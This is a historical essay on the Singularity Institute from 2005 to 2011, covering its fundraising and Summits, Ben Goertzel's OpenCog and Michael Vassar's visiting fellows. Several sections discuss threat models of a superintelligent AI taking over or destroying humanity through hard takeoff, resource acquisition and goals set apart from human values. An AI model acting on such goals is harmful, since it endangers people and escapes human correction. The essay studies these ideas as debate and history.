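# The Singularity Institute from 2005 to 2011, under Tyler Emerson and Michael Vassar

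## Tyler Emerson's years: the move to the Bay Area, Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It spent its first years in the Atlanta area, funded by small donations. In 2005 it moved to California, and from then until the end of 2011 its leaders held three different views of what it should do first. Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004, wanted to attract donors and a public following. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to build general AI in the open. Michael Vassar, president from 2009, looked for unusually able people to train.

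The institute used "singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than human intelligence. It expected this to come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to think and learn across the whole range of tasks that people can do. Such a machine could work on its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. In a hard takeoff, this process would take an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could step in, while in a soft takeoff the change would be gradual. A programmer who got the AI's goals wrong might have no second try in a hard takeoff. The institute's remedy was what it called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI designed to have goals that stay good for humanity.

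Before Yudkowsky had this worry, he aimed to bring superhuman AI about, and in January 2000 he published "The Plan to Singularity". Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology, places his change of mind between 2000 and 2003, when he came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings good morals has every reason to hurry, because the machine will work out its own ethics and each year of delay is a year without its help. Giving up that belief is a strong reason not to hurry.

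The older aim of accelerating the singularity still appeared in the institute's publications as late as May 2004. One sentence in its list of common questions advised anyone who wished to accelerate the singularity to accelerate AI, and anyone who wished to protect it to work on Friendly AI. The list appeared in the institute's first bulletin, by Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*. The bulletin also described the institute's plan to write the world's first AGI, a "seed AI" able to improve itself. The institute would not start until it had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Two people, including Yudkowsky, had so far joined the programming team.

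### The case for donors and a public first

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman AI, that the institute needed an executive director and some extremely bright programmers. Emerson became executive director in March 2004. The bulletin listed his strengths as management, marketing, fundraising and planning, and described his task as building a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI.

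The same bulletin shows how little money the institute had. The two largest gifts of March and April 2004 totalled $8,200, and five monthly donors gave a combined $280 a month. The institute was also seeking $10,000 from major donors to match other people's gifts, with all the money going towards what Emerson called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. One donor had so far pledged $2,000.

The best case for Emerson's view is that money and standing had to come before research. Friendly AI is a hard problem that needs very gifted people working for years, and they need salaries. Donors will not pay for work on a danger they have never heard of, and gifted people will not stake a career on one that nobody respectable takes seriously. Emerson said much the same in April 2006, in comments under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!. He wrote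 that to hire and fund researchers, the institute had to develop "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy, and so on". A year later, in the press release *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) also argued for haste, saying that people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over how AI would turn out and that only a small group of scientists knew what the issues were.

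One reader of the blog, signing as Kip, pointed out that the institute's website still listed its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Kip asked why, if its members now feared that the event would go badly, they didn't spend the money on delaying it. Emerson answered that parts of the site were four or five years out of date. The institute wanted to learn whether Friendly AI was workable, and to build it only if the research showed that it was. He also assumed that somebody would probably make a self-improving machine some day, in which case delay is worth little unless researchers use the time. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle Kip's question, because it is possible to pursue both delay and research. A publicity campaign also makes the problem worse, because most people who learn about the Singularity at a celebration of it will not come away wanting caution.

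### From Atlanta to Peter Thiel

Emerson's first campaigns cost little. Volunteers built a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", to coincide with the release of the film *I, Robot* in July 2004. It argued that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not make machines moral, though many people believed they would. Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director. The institute also sponsored the yearly conference of the World Transhumanist Association, a society that promoted using technology to enhance human beings.

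On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many technology companies and their investors were based. Before the end of the year it found a patron in Peter Thiel, who had co-founded the payments company PayPal, ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital and had made the first outside investment in Facebook. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched other donors' gifts up to $100,000, and the drive reached that limit, according to Timelines. Less than two years earlier, the institute had been short of pledges for a match a tenth that size. Thiel joined the board of advisors on 13 February 2006.

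The Fight Aging! post credited Emerson with turning a personal venture into a professional advocacy group and said Thiel's name would count for a great deal among the rich. Emerson modestly wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because he admired the institute's objectives "and especially" Yudkowsky's work. Emerson had courted Thiel, the largest donor of the period, and his statement that Thiel came in good part for the research weakens the case for putting publicity first.

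Thiel explained his giving to the journalist Ronald Bailey in a September 2007 interview, published in Reason as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". His rule was to fund work that markets would not, because its benefits were spread over all of humanity and its horizon of twenty to forty years was too long for a company. He also thought such work was too odd for governments or universities. He declined to put a probability on the Singularity, and compared it to a communist revolution as seen from the early twentieth century. Nobody then could have said how likely one was, he argued, but people would have done well to worry about it.

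In the same interview, Bailey asked Thiel about Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had urged the world to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and that the best course was "to just hit the accelerator really hard". This fits less well with the institute's policy, which was to write no dangerous program until it had a proof of safety. Someone could hold both views by treating speed in free countries as a safety measure, but a donor who wants to accelerate has no special reason to fund work on such a proof.

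Thiel's gifts grew, and in May 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) gives a lower figure for that year, $125,000. Reinhart was a prospective donor who went through the institute's Form 990s, the public returns that American charities file with the tax authority. The two figures need not conflict, since a matching donor pays only as others give, and may pay in the following year. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which brought the large gifts of 2007 to $323,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, and Timelines has Thiel's support running until 2015, so well over a million dollars of that total came after 2007. Friendly AI was still one of his smaller causes; in 2006 he had pledged a $3.5 million match to the Methuselah Foundation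 for research on ageing.

Thiel later turned against the institute. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes a talk at the Oxford Union in which he remembered the institute as "accelerationist" and utopian, and said that by 2015 it had "sort of devolved" into an escapist camp and gone from transhumanism to something Luddite. In a later lecture, which Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reported from recordings, he named Yudkowsky as the kind of person who might be the Antichrist of the twenty-first century, a Luddite who wants to stop all science. His memory of the early institute is about half right, and he seems to have heard the part he agreed with. The institute had published plenty about speeding up the Singularity, which Kip found easily in 2006. But its founding purpose already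 contained the word "Friendly", and by 2004 it had committed not to build first and check afterwards.

### The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2011

Emerson's main tool was the Summit, a public conference where famous people would discuss the Singularity. The first was held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and was free to attend. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, passed on the press release. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before, gave the keynote. The other speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, head of Stanford's AI laboratory. The writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. Emerson and Thiel moderated. Emerson was seeking legitimacy, and for that Stanford's name was worth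 more than the credit. When the Fight Aging! post named the institute as the driving force behind the day, he objected that this was a Stanford event, which the university's Symbolic Systems Program had organised and the institute had only co-sponsored.

In 2007 the institute ran the conference itself, over two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The seventeen speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, director of research at Google. The third Summit, in San Jose in October 2008, featured Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI. The press release *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008) named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the Summit's founders. The conference went to New York in October 2009 and drew more than 800 people, according to the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*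 (Myers, 2009). It returned to San Francisco in August 2010 and to New York in October 2011.

Only the Stanford Summit was free. In August 2007 Emerson advertised tickets at $50, including two lunches and a reception, and by 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498. Reinhart wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. He is wrong about both, since Emerson was already selling tickets in 2007 and the 2006 press release lists sponsors. Reinhart's own reading of the tax returns also supports the earlier date for charging, because he found the first income from programmes in 2007 and attributed all such income to the Summit.

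The institute deliberately charged only $50 for the 2007 Summit. Emerson noted that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that the institute wanted a large audience. The low price meant a subsidy, since the Summit cost $101,577 and the institute would have needed about 2,030 paying guests to cover that from tickets alone. Costs rose each year, but fees and sponsorship kept pace, and in 2010 the Summit made its first surplus. Reinhart, who had expected a drain on the budget, concluded that whatever good the conference did now came at no expense to other work. The Summit's financial management is hard to fault. Emerson had left by 2010, so his successors deserve credit for the surplus, but he had begun building the audience and sponsorship behind it.

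### DeepMind's founders and the 2010 Summit

Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at the August 2010 summit about building AGI on principles taken from the brain. His opening slide showed the name of a company that nobody had yet mentioned in public, DeepMind. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his real aim was to get one minute with Thiel.

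Accounts differ on how Hassabis got Thiel's investment. Business Insider, citing a report in The New York Times, says they met at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, caught the attention of Thiel, also a strong player, with a remark about the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of a biography of Hassabis, says that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. These accounts are compatible if the party was part of the Summit, and Thiel did host a party to open the 2007 Summit. The reported sums also agree closely. Hodson says Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, while Business Insider says he invested about $2.25 million, which was close to the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

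DeepMind's founders went to the Summit to reach Thiel, and he invested. Nobody can say whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere. The episode was an odd success for Emerson's strategy. The conference brought able people and rich people together, as he had hoped, and the money went to a company trying to build AGI. Thiel's stake in it was larger than everything he ever gave to the institute.

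### What the fame was worth

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a school of technology that Kurzweil had helped to found. Joshua Fox, a supporter who had found the institute's website by chance in 2005, later looked back on the Summit in *The Singularity Wars*. He described it as the institute's main publicity device, a way of getting "geek heroes" to vouch for its seriousness, "if not its views", by turning up. He also thought it had always been off-topic. Speakers talked about whatever interested them, and even the institute's own people strayed from the intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky meant by "Singularity". Kurzweil used the word for the general acceleration of technology, and most of the audience were his followers. They applauded wildly when he walked on in 2009, and the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009),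 who was no admirer, compared him to a king coming down after the play to give his judgment.

A famous guest could therefore endorse the question without endorsing the institute's answer. Hofstadter is the clearest example. The institute's 2007 press release quoted him as saying that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to look into the Singularity. He had also said that the idea seemed wild, and he said nothing there about Friendly AI. Hodson recounts that Thiel, speaking at the 2009 Summit, said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up. Working computer scientists may hardly have noticed the conference. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. One student's account is weak evidence, though Berkeley was close to the institute.

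Fox listed Kurzweil, the best-known name the institute could show its donors, as a board member from 2007 to 2010. A commenter on Fox's essay who had read the board's minutes replied that Kurzweil had attended one meeting at most and, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson, "didn't know he was on the Board" for most of that time. The commenter had arrived after these events and claimed no first-hand knowledge, so the account rests on a later reading of the minutes. Fox accepted it and changed his text.

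The best evidence for Emerson's side is the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, published in December 2009. It was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Norvig had spoken at the Summit two years before. Nothing proves that the Summit led to the mention, but this is the kind of result we would expect if Emerson was right: a leading researcher hears about the problem in respectable company and then passes it on to students. Reinhart made a similar but more general argument, that friendly press coverage would make strange ideas less shocking and experts who had feared ridicule more willing to work on them. He granted that such benefits are hard to measure.

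Emerson ended up with a narrower donor base than he had set out to build. Reinhart had expected to find many small donors, but found that Thiel and a handful of others supplied most of the money. Not all of the large donors came through the Summit. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004, before the first Summit, and in December 2010 he and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, offered to match $125,000 in donations. The reader of the minutes said that Evans was one of the people the institute's writings on AI had brought in, and that there had never been enough of them. Writing about high technology did not attract or produce enough readers who could think sanely about the future, so Yudkowsky turned to teaching people how to think.

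Emerson left early in 2009, a few months after the San Jose Summit. On 16 February Vassar announced that he was the institute's president. Goertzel, its director of research since 2007, kept that title until 2010.

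## Ben Goertzel as director of research and the dispute over building AI

Ben Goertzel had been trying to build AGI for years when the institute made him its director of research. During the dot-com boom he founded Webmind, a New York company with more than 120 employees, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from his time at the institute. Webmind ran out of money when the boom ended. He then ran Novamente, which sold characters for online games and virtual worlds and had its own AGI design, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*.

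In his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think very hard about safety. During the visit Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, the institute's programming language for building AGI, which it cancelled in 2003. So both men thought someone should build AGI, but they disagreed about who and how. In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote of Goertzel's work, "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die," and added that he would be working for Goertzel if he didn't believe this. The two men began working together about two years later.

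### The case for building openly

Goertzel set out his position in an October 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published on its site. He agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and he considered AGI ethics a very important problem. But he doubted that theory alone could solve it, because nobody had built an AGI and any theory of how one would treat people had no observations to support it.

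Goertzel wanted researchers to start with limited systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and to develop a theory of AI thinking and ethics by studying them. Humanity would then decide what to do next, knowing far more than it did in 2010. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology.

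Some of this knowledge may well be impossible to get without building AI. People cannot write down most of what they value, because they know it through habit and sympathy rather than as rules. Goertzel expected machines to learn these values best by interacting with people, and a researcher cannot test that without a machine. Delay also had drawbacks, since people were dying of diseases that AGI might help to cure, and other dangerous technologies were advancing anyway. He did not believe the world would stop voluntarily, and he worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff.

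The plan works only if the early systems are weak enough to study safely and similar enough to later ones for the findings to apply to them. Watching a robot maid behave well while its owner can switch it off doesn't show how it would behave if the owner couldn't. Goertzel answered that progress would be gradual enough for researchers to learn as they went.

### OpenCog and the director's title

OpenCog was Goertzel's attempt to do this in public, as an open-source project whose code anyone could read, use and change. In 2008 the institute gave it a grant, and Novamente donated a large body of software and designs from 2001 to 2007, according to Timelines. Google paid eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer through its Summer of Code, a programme that funds students to write open-source software. This gave the institute, which had been looking for programmers since 2003, a cheap way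 to get some.

Goertzel did not expect any one technique to produce general intelligence, so OpenCog combined several with different strengths and weaknesses. The techniques shared a store of knowledge, so each could use what the others had found. One of them, Probabilistic Logic Networks, comes up in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011. In ordinary logic, "Rex barks" follows from "all dogs bark" and "Rex is a dog". Probabilistic logic can be used to work out how strongly to believe that Rex barks when the starting point is only that most dogs do.

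At the 2009 Summit, Goertzel spoke about virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists as steps towards AGI. The New Atlantis reported that he had titled a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now said that seven years were left. The ten years ended in 2016 without a Singularity, though he had said that people would have to really try.

Sources disagree about when Goertzel became director of research. Timelines, which relies on the institute's own history, gives 2007. Others give 2008, the year of the grant, and Goertzel linked the title to the funding of OpenCog. The institute is the better authority on its own appointments, so 2007 is more likely. His 2025 essay places the job in the "early aughts", several years too early. He still held the title in January 2010 and had given it up by October.

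According to the Lifeboat biography, Goertzel was responsible for directing the institute's whole research division. He wrote in the IEET essay that, in practice, he never directed any of its research except OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. The institute's tie to OpenCog weakened greatly when Vassar took over from Emerson. Once the institute decided that the project was outside its focus, Goertzel saw no sense in keeping the title of director of research. He stayed on as an advisor and credited the institute with getting OpenCog started.

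The appointment puzzled people who took the institute's warnings seriously. In *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong (January 2010) asked LessWrong readers what to tell someone set on building an AI. Wei Dai, a regular on the site, replied by asking why the institute had hired Goertzel. Goertzel was then helping another researcher, Hugo de Garis, to build an AI at Xiamen University with a Chinese government grant, which made it hard to see how the institute could persuade anyone else to give up building AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". Another reader asked how much of this harmlessness was sane thinking and how much was perceived impotence, and Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence." In other words, he accepted a research director who was building AGI because he expected Goertzel to fail.

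The institute more likely appointed Goertzel to gain credibility, which fits Emerson's search for well-known allies. A reader in the same discussion quoted a post from inside the institute about its efforts to become more credible. According to the post, some people had said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, so the institute took on OpenCog. Others had complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, so it made a professor director of research. The post said that nothing changed either time. In a later exchange on LessWrong, a commenter who referred to the institute as "us" said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and that Emerson had just thought it a good idea to fund one of his projects. The exchange ended with the judgement that the appointment was a mistake on Emerson's part. These remarks came after the two sides had fallen out over AGI, and they play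 down the relationship, since an organisation does not usually make someone its director of research just because it funds his project.

The institute's tax returns show a change of direction over the same years. The institute stated its main purpose on each Form 990, and Timelines has collected these statements. From 2000 to 2006 the purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it became "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a community of researchers working on AGI and on Friendly AI. In 2010 the institute narrowed the first aim to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and added a much broader aim, to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in other ways.

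The dates match Goertzel's arrival and departure, and "Artificial General Intelligence" was the name of his field. But the institute already intended to build an AI before he came, so the change in 2007 mainly added his vocabulary and his interest in a research community. The return for 2009 kept the old wording, although Vassar was president for most of that year. The forms contain no reasons for the changes, and Goertzel may have had nothing to do with either one.

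### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay after readers sympathetic to the institute filled the comments on one of his posts about OpenCog. Many of them said that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone, and some hoped that his project would fail. He used the name "the Scary Idea" for their belief that making progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Anyone who accepts this should neither build AGI nor publish work on how to build it. The institute later described such reluctance to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

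Goertzel had at least skimmed everything that Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the idea. He therefore put one together himself, from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly towards values that have little or no respect for ours.
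3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would probably be unable to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human. He had no strong view on how a takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. The outcome, in his view, would depend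 on features of the system that experiments with early AGIs would reveal.

His reply about values is weak, because the variety he mentions is all among human beings and tells us little about a machine that has learned human values slightly wrong. His argument is stronger when he says that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. The institute's sympathisers seem to have felt the lack of a clear argument too. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), someone asked a commenter to write up a point as an essay, "ideally, as a piece of SIAI literature". Three days after Goertzel's post, a LessWrong user posted a list of what they would like the institute to publish.

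Goertzel also appealed to authority, naming Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. In 2025, however, he called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* an "influential anti-AGI work" and traced every idea in it to Yudkowsky.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could make a provably safe AGI. A proof applies to a mathematical model, but a real machine obeys physical laws that scientists may yet revise. The proof would also need an exact goal, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into one. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He wrote that his own design, GOLEM, might be a path to provable safety and was closer to it than anything the institute had made public. But it needed far too much computing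 power to be practical.

Goertzel's objections to the institute's programme are serious, but they do not make his own programme safer. If nobody can say exactly what a safe AGI should aim at, neither could the people building OpenCog. The impossibility of proving an AGI safe is a reason to build one without a proof only for someone who already thinks that it would probably turn out well, or that people could correct it in time.

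### The institute's answers

On LessWrong, much of the argument was about whether a very intelligent machine would have its own reasons to keep people around. One participant held that such a machine would gain more from cooperating with humanity indefinitely than from destroying humanity for a short-term benefit. Another brought in comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse, because nobody can do everything at once. The reply was that a superintelligence might instead be able to take its trading partners apart and use the material to make something more productive. Trade would then have to be worth more to it than the atoms in our bodies, and dealing with such slow partners might not be worth the effort. This is a strong objection to relying on the machine's self-interest, but it doesn't rule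 out Goertzel's hope that the machine would care about people.

Goertzel's debate with Muehlhauser began in January 2012 with a long list of points on which they agreed. Both thought that AGI was likely within the century, that it might destroy humanity, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected that they differed about how to reason. His standard was logic, probability theory and decision theory, together with psychologists' findings on how people fall short of them. Goertzel replied that this kind of rationality had no track record, and that the proofs showing probability theory to be the one correct way to reason assume unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser answered that finite beings can approximate an ideal, and that science had done better than faith because it came closer to that ideal.

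They came closer to the question of safety when Goertzel imagined a machine that wanted to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He felt that this goal was stupid, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and wanted a concept of intelligence that accounted for this. But he had always defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which leaves the choice of goal open. Muehlhauser pointed out that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's values. A machine with that goal could pursue it very intelligently. Muehlhauser was right by Goertzel's own definition, and Goertzel conceded that he did not have all the answers.

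In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed Bostrom's argument that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. This could bring them into conflict with people even if they weren't hostile. Goertzel objected to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He later said that he accepted the thesis in theory, but that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values.

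A reader who replied to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* urged the institute's side to stop citing the thesis, because AI researchers could so easily sidestep it in this way. The reader thought it was enough to say that neither Goertzel nor his critics knew anything useful about which goals a very powerful mind could have. This is a better argument than Muehlhauser's because it leaves the builder to show that the machine will be safe. Goertzel could still answer that people would find out by experimenting. The dispute then depends on the speed of takeoff. His method is the sensible one if early systems give years of warning, but without that warning, the most informative experiment may cause a disaster that leaves no chance to run another.

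In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel responded with much the same case he had made in 2010. He had refined his point about random minds, now saying that such a mind probably would not care about people but that nobody was going to build one. Developers would make "mind children", machines that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He also argued that AGI is less likely to end up with one group's narrow goals when thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it together. He thought fear would drive the work underground or hand control of it to a small elite.

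Goertzel supported the link between intelligence and kindness by pointing to mammals, which are more intelligent and compassionate than reptiles, and to humans, whose sympathy reaches further than that of most other mammals. But humans also slaughter billions of other mammals every year, which weakens the example as evidence that a more intelligent species would treat us well. He took some encouragement from large language models, because training can shape how they behave, though he did not expect them to become AGI. One reader objected that he had overstated the book's claim, which was about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel was working on a different technique, a successor to OpenCog called Hyperon.

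## Michael Vassar's presidency and the visiting fellows

Vassar came to the presidency from business. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself*, his letter to supporters dated 16 February 2009, he listed a degree in biochemistry, an MBA, service with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan and an online music licensing firm he had founded and was now leaving. He had supported the institute since its founding, and in the summer of 2007 he raised a $200,000 challenge grant for it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. He had also written about the dangers of nanotechnology. In a 2004 talk to transhumanists, *Memes and Rational Decisions*, he discussed how people could reduce existential risk, the risk of a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future.

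In the letter, Vassar promised that the institute would build on the Summit and do more research, both in-house and through grants to outside scholars. He gave the example of Shane Legg, who had won an institute prize for his work on machine superintelligence and would co-found DeepMind the following year. Vassar also planned to ask experts when they expected advanced AI and how dangerous they thought it would be. Above all, he wanted to publish research that "improves the quality of our thinking" about AI and its safety.

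### Careful thinkers as the scarce resource

Vassar kept Emerson's conference going but let the support for OpenCog lapse. He differed from Emerson mainly in whom he hoped to reach. Emerson wanted a large audience and respectable allies, which required the institute to avoid putting people off. One LessWrong commenter understood Vassar to believe that anyone who stopped thinking about existential risk because of an odd remark by Yudkowsky was too irrational to be much use on the problem.

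At a party before the 2010 Summit, Vassar told a reporter for The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* that either robots would kill you and everyone you love or you would live forever. Very clever people could make a strong case for each outcome, he said, so it was worth paying attention. But if clever people can argue well for opposite conclusions, somebody has to be able to tell which argument is better. In December 2010 Vassar (2010) presented the institute at Breakthrough Philanthropy, an evening of talks in San Francisco. According to the description of his talk, the visiting fellows were some of "the world's most careful thinkers", and the institute was preparing them to work on these problems in their later careers.

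This approach makes most sense in a field where people can't count on learning from failure. Engineers can correct a bad theory of bridges after a bridge falls down, but people with a bad theory of superhuman AI may not discover the mistake until it is too late to correct it. Until then, their main protection against error is careful thinking. Money and programmers won't help if they go to the wrong project, and could do harm, so it is reasonable to look first for the few people who can tell which project is right.

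But the same lack of feedback makes good thinkers hard to recognise. If nobody can check a person's views on superhuman AI, an organisation may judge people by whether they share its views. Vassar's plan also assumes that good reasoning is a general skill that people can learn on one subject and use on another.

### From the essays to an invitation

The institute found most of its fellows through Yudkowsky's writing. From 2006 he wrote essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson, about how people deceive themselves and how they could reason better. He used these essays to start LessWrong in February 2009 and finished the series, known as the Sequences, in April. He had already told the SL4 list in 2003 that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract brilliant programmers, according to Timelines. In its review of 2009, the institute called LessWrong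 "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of the fellows had first heard of the institute there.

The essays helped the institute select people before it spent anything on them. They were long and demanding, so anyone who read them all and then argued about them in public had shown both interest and some ability.

Mike Blume's route was typical. Kaj Sotala, another fellow, interviewed him in the spring of 2010 for *Travel diary, days 38-47*, a post on the blog Sotala kept under the name xuenay. Blume was studying for a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara when he found Yudkowsky's essays through Reddit links. He began posting on LessWrong and became one of its more highly rated authors. Then Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, passed through town and proposed a meeting of the site's readers. The next day she talked to him about existential risk.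 She argued that billions of lives were at stake, so someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the disaster should value that chance as highly as a sure way to save millions. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara.

Salamon had to counter the effect of some of the institute's earlier recruiting. A page Yudkowsky wrote in about 2002 had warned that even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough to work on Friendly AI. Several readers said it had convinced them that the institute could use them only as donors. Salamon (2009) invited applications that December in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, and wrote that brilliant people had failed to get in touch because they doubted they were good enough. "Let us be the one to say 'no,'" she urged. Nineteen people soon emailed her. Yudkowsky told readers that his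 old page was only about the final programming team, and that Salamon and "the Vassarian lineage" could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

### The house in Santa Clara

The institute ran a summer intern programme in 2008. In the summer of 2009 it put fifteen LessWrong readers in a large house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a list of projects. From December it took people all year round, for stays of one week to three months. It paid for their room and board, and for flights when needed. Salamon handled applications, and Jasen Murray later ran the programme.

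Salamon's 2009 list of projects included research on decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, popular videos, and work on LessWrong and its wiki. She looked for people who were capable, serious about rationality, and keen to reduce existential risk. It also helped to have legal training, experience managing people, or "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help someone notice what the others had missed.

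One fellow spent a month at the institute in the summer of 2010, which he enjoyed and described in *sing faq*. He called the institute a "startup think-tank" with little money and few permanent staff, where he did whatever needed doing that day. He taught someone to program in C, helped write a grant application to the National Science Foundation, prepared for the Summit and proofread other people's work. He also drafted a paper on Goodhart's Law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control things. For example, a link between inflation and unemployment may disappear when central bankers try to lower one by changing the other. He argued that AIs would face a version of this problem, especially as they grew more powerful.

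Blume tried writing papers, decided that others were better at it, and became the house's technician. He set up a private copy of LessWrong for internal discussion and a network for people working elsewhere. At first only Salamon could drive the house's one car, so Blume got his driving licence too. He liked the company and the conversation at all hours, and agreed with Vassar's comparison of the house to a university.

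Unlike a university, however, the house had no timetable. Sotala wrote that he and others found it hard to adapt to a programme in which people could do whatever they wanted, though he came to prefer it. In the spring of 2010 the fellows began using a points system that showed which projects were thought most valuable. Blume wanted the programme to get better at helping people become disciplined and productive, which he had struggled with himself. Salamon (2010), in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, was open about the problem and asked for people who could walk into "an unstructured environment" and create their own projects, though such people are rare and have the least need for a programme.

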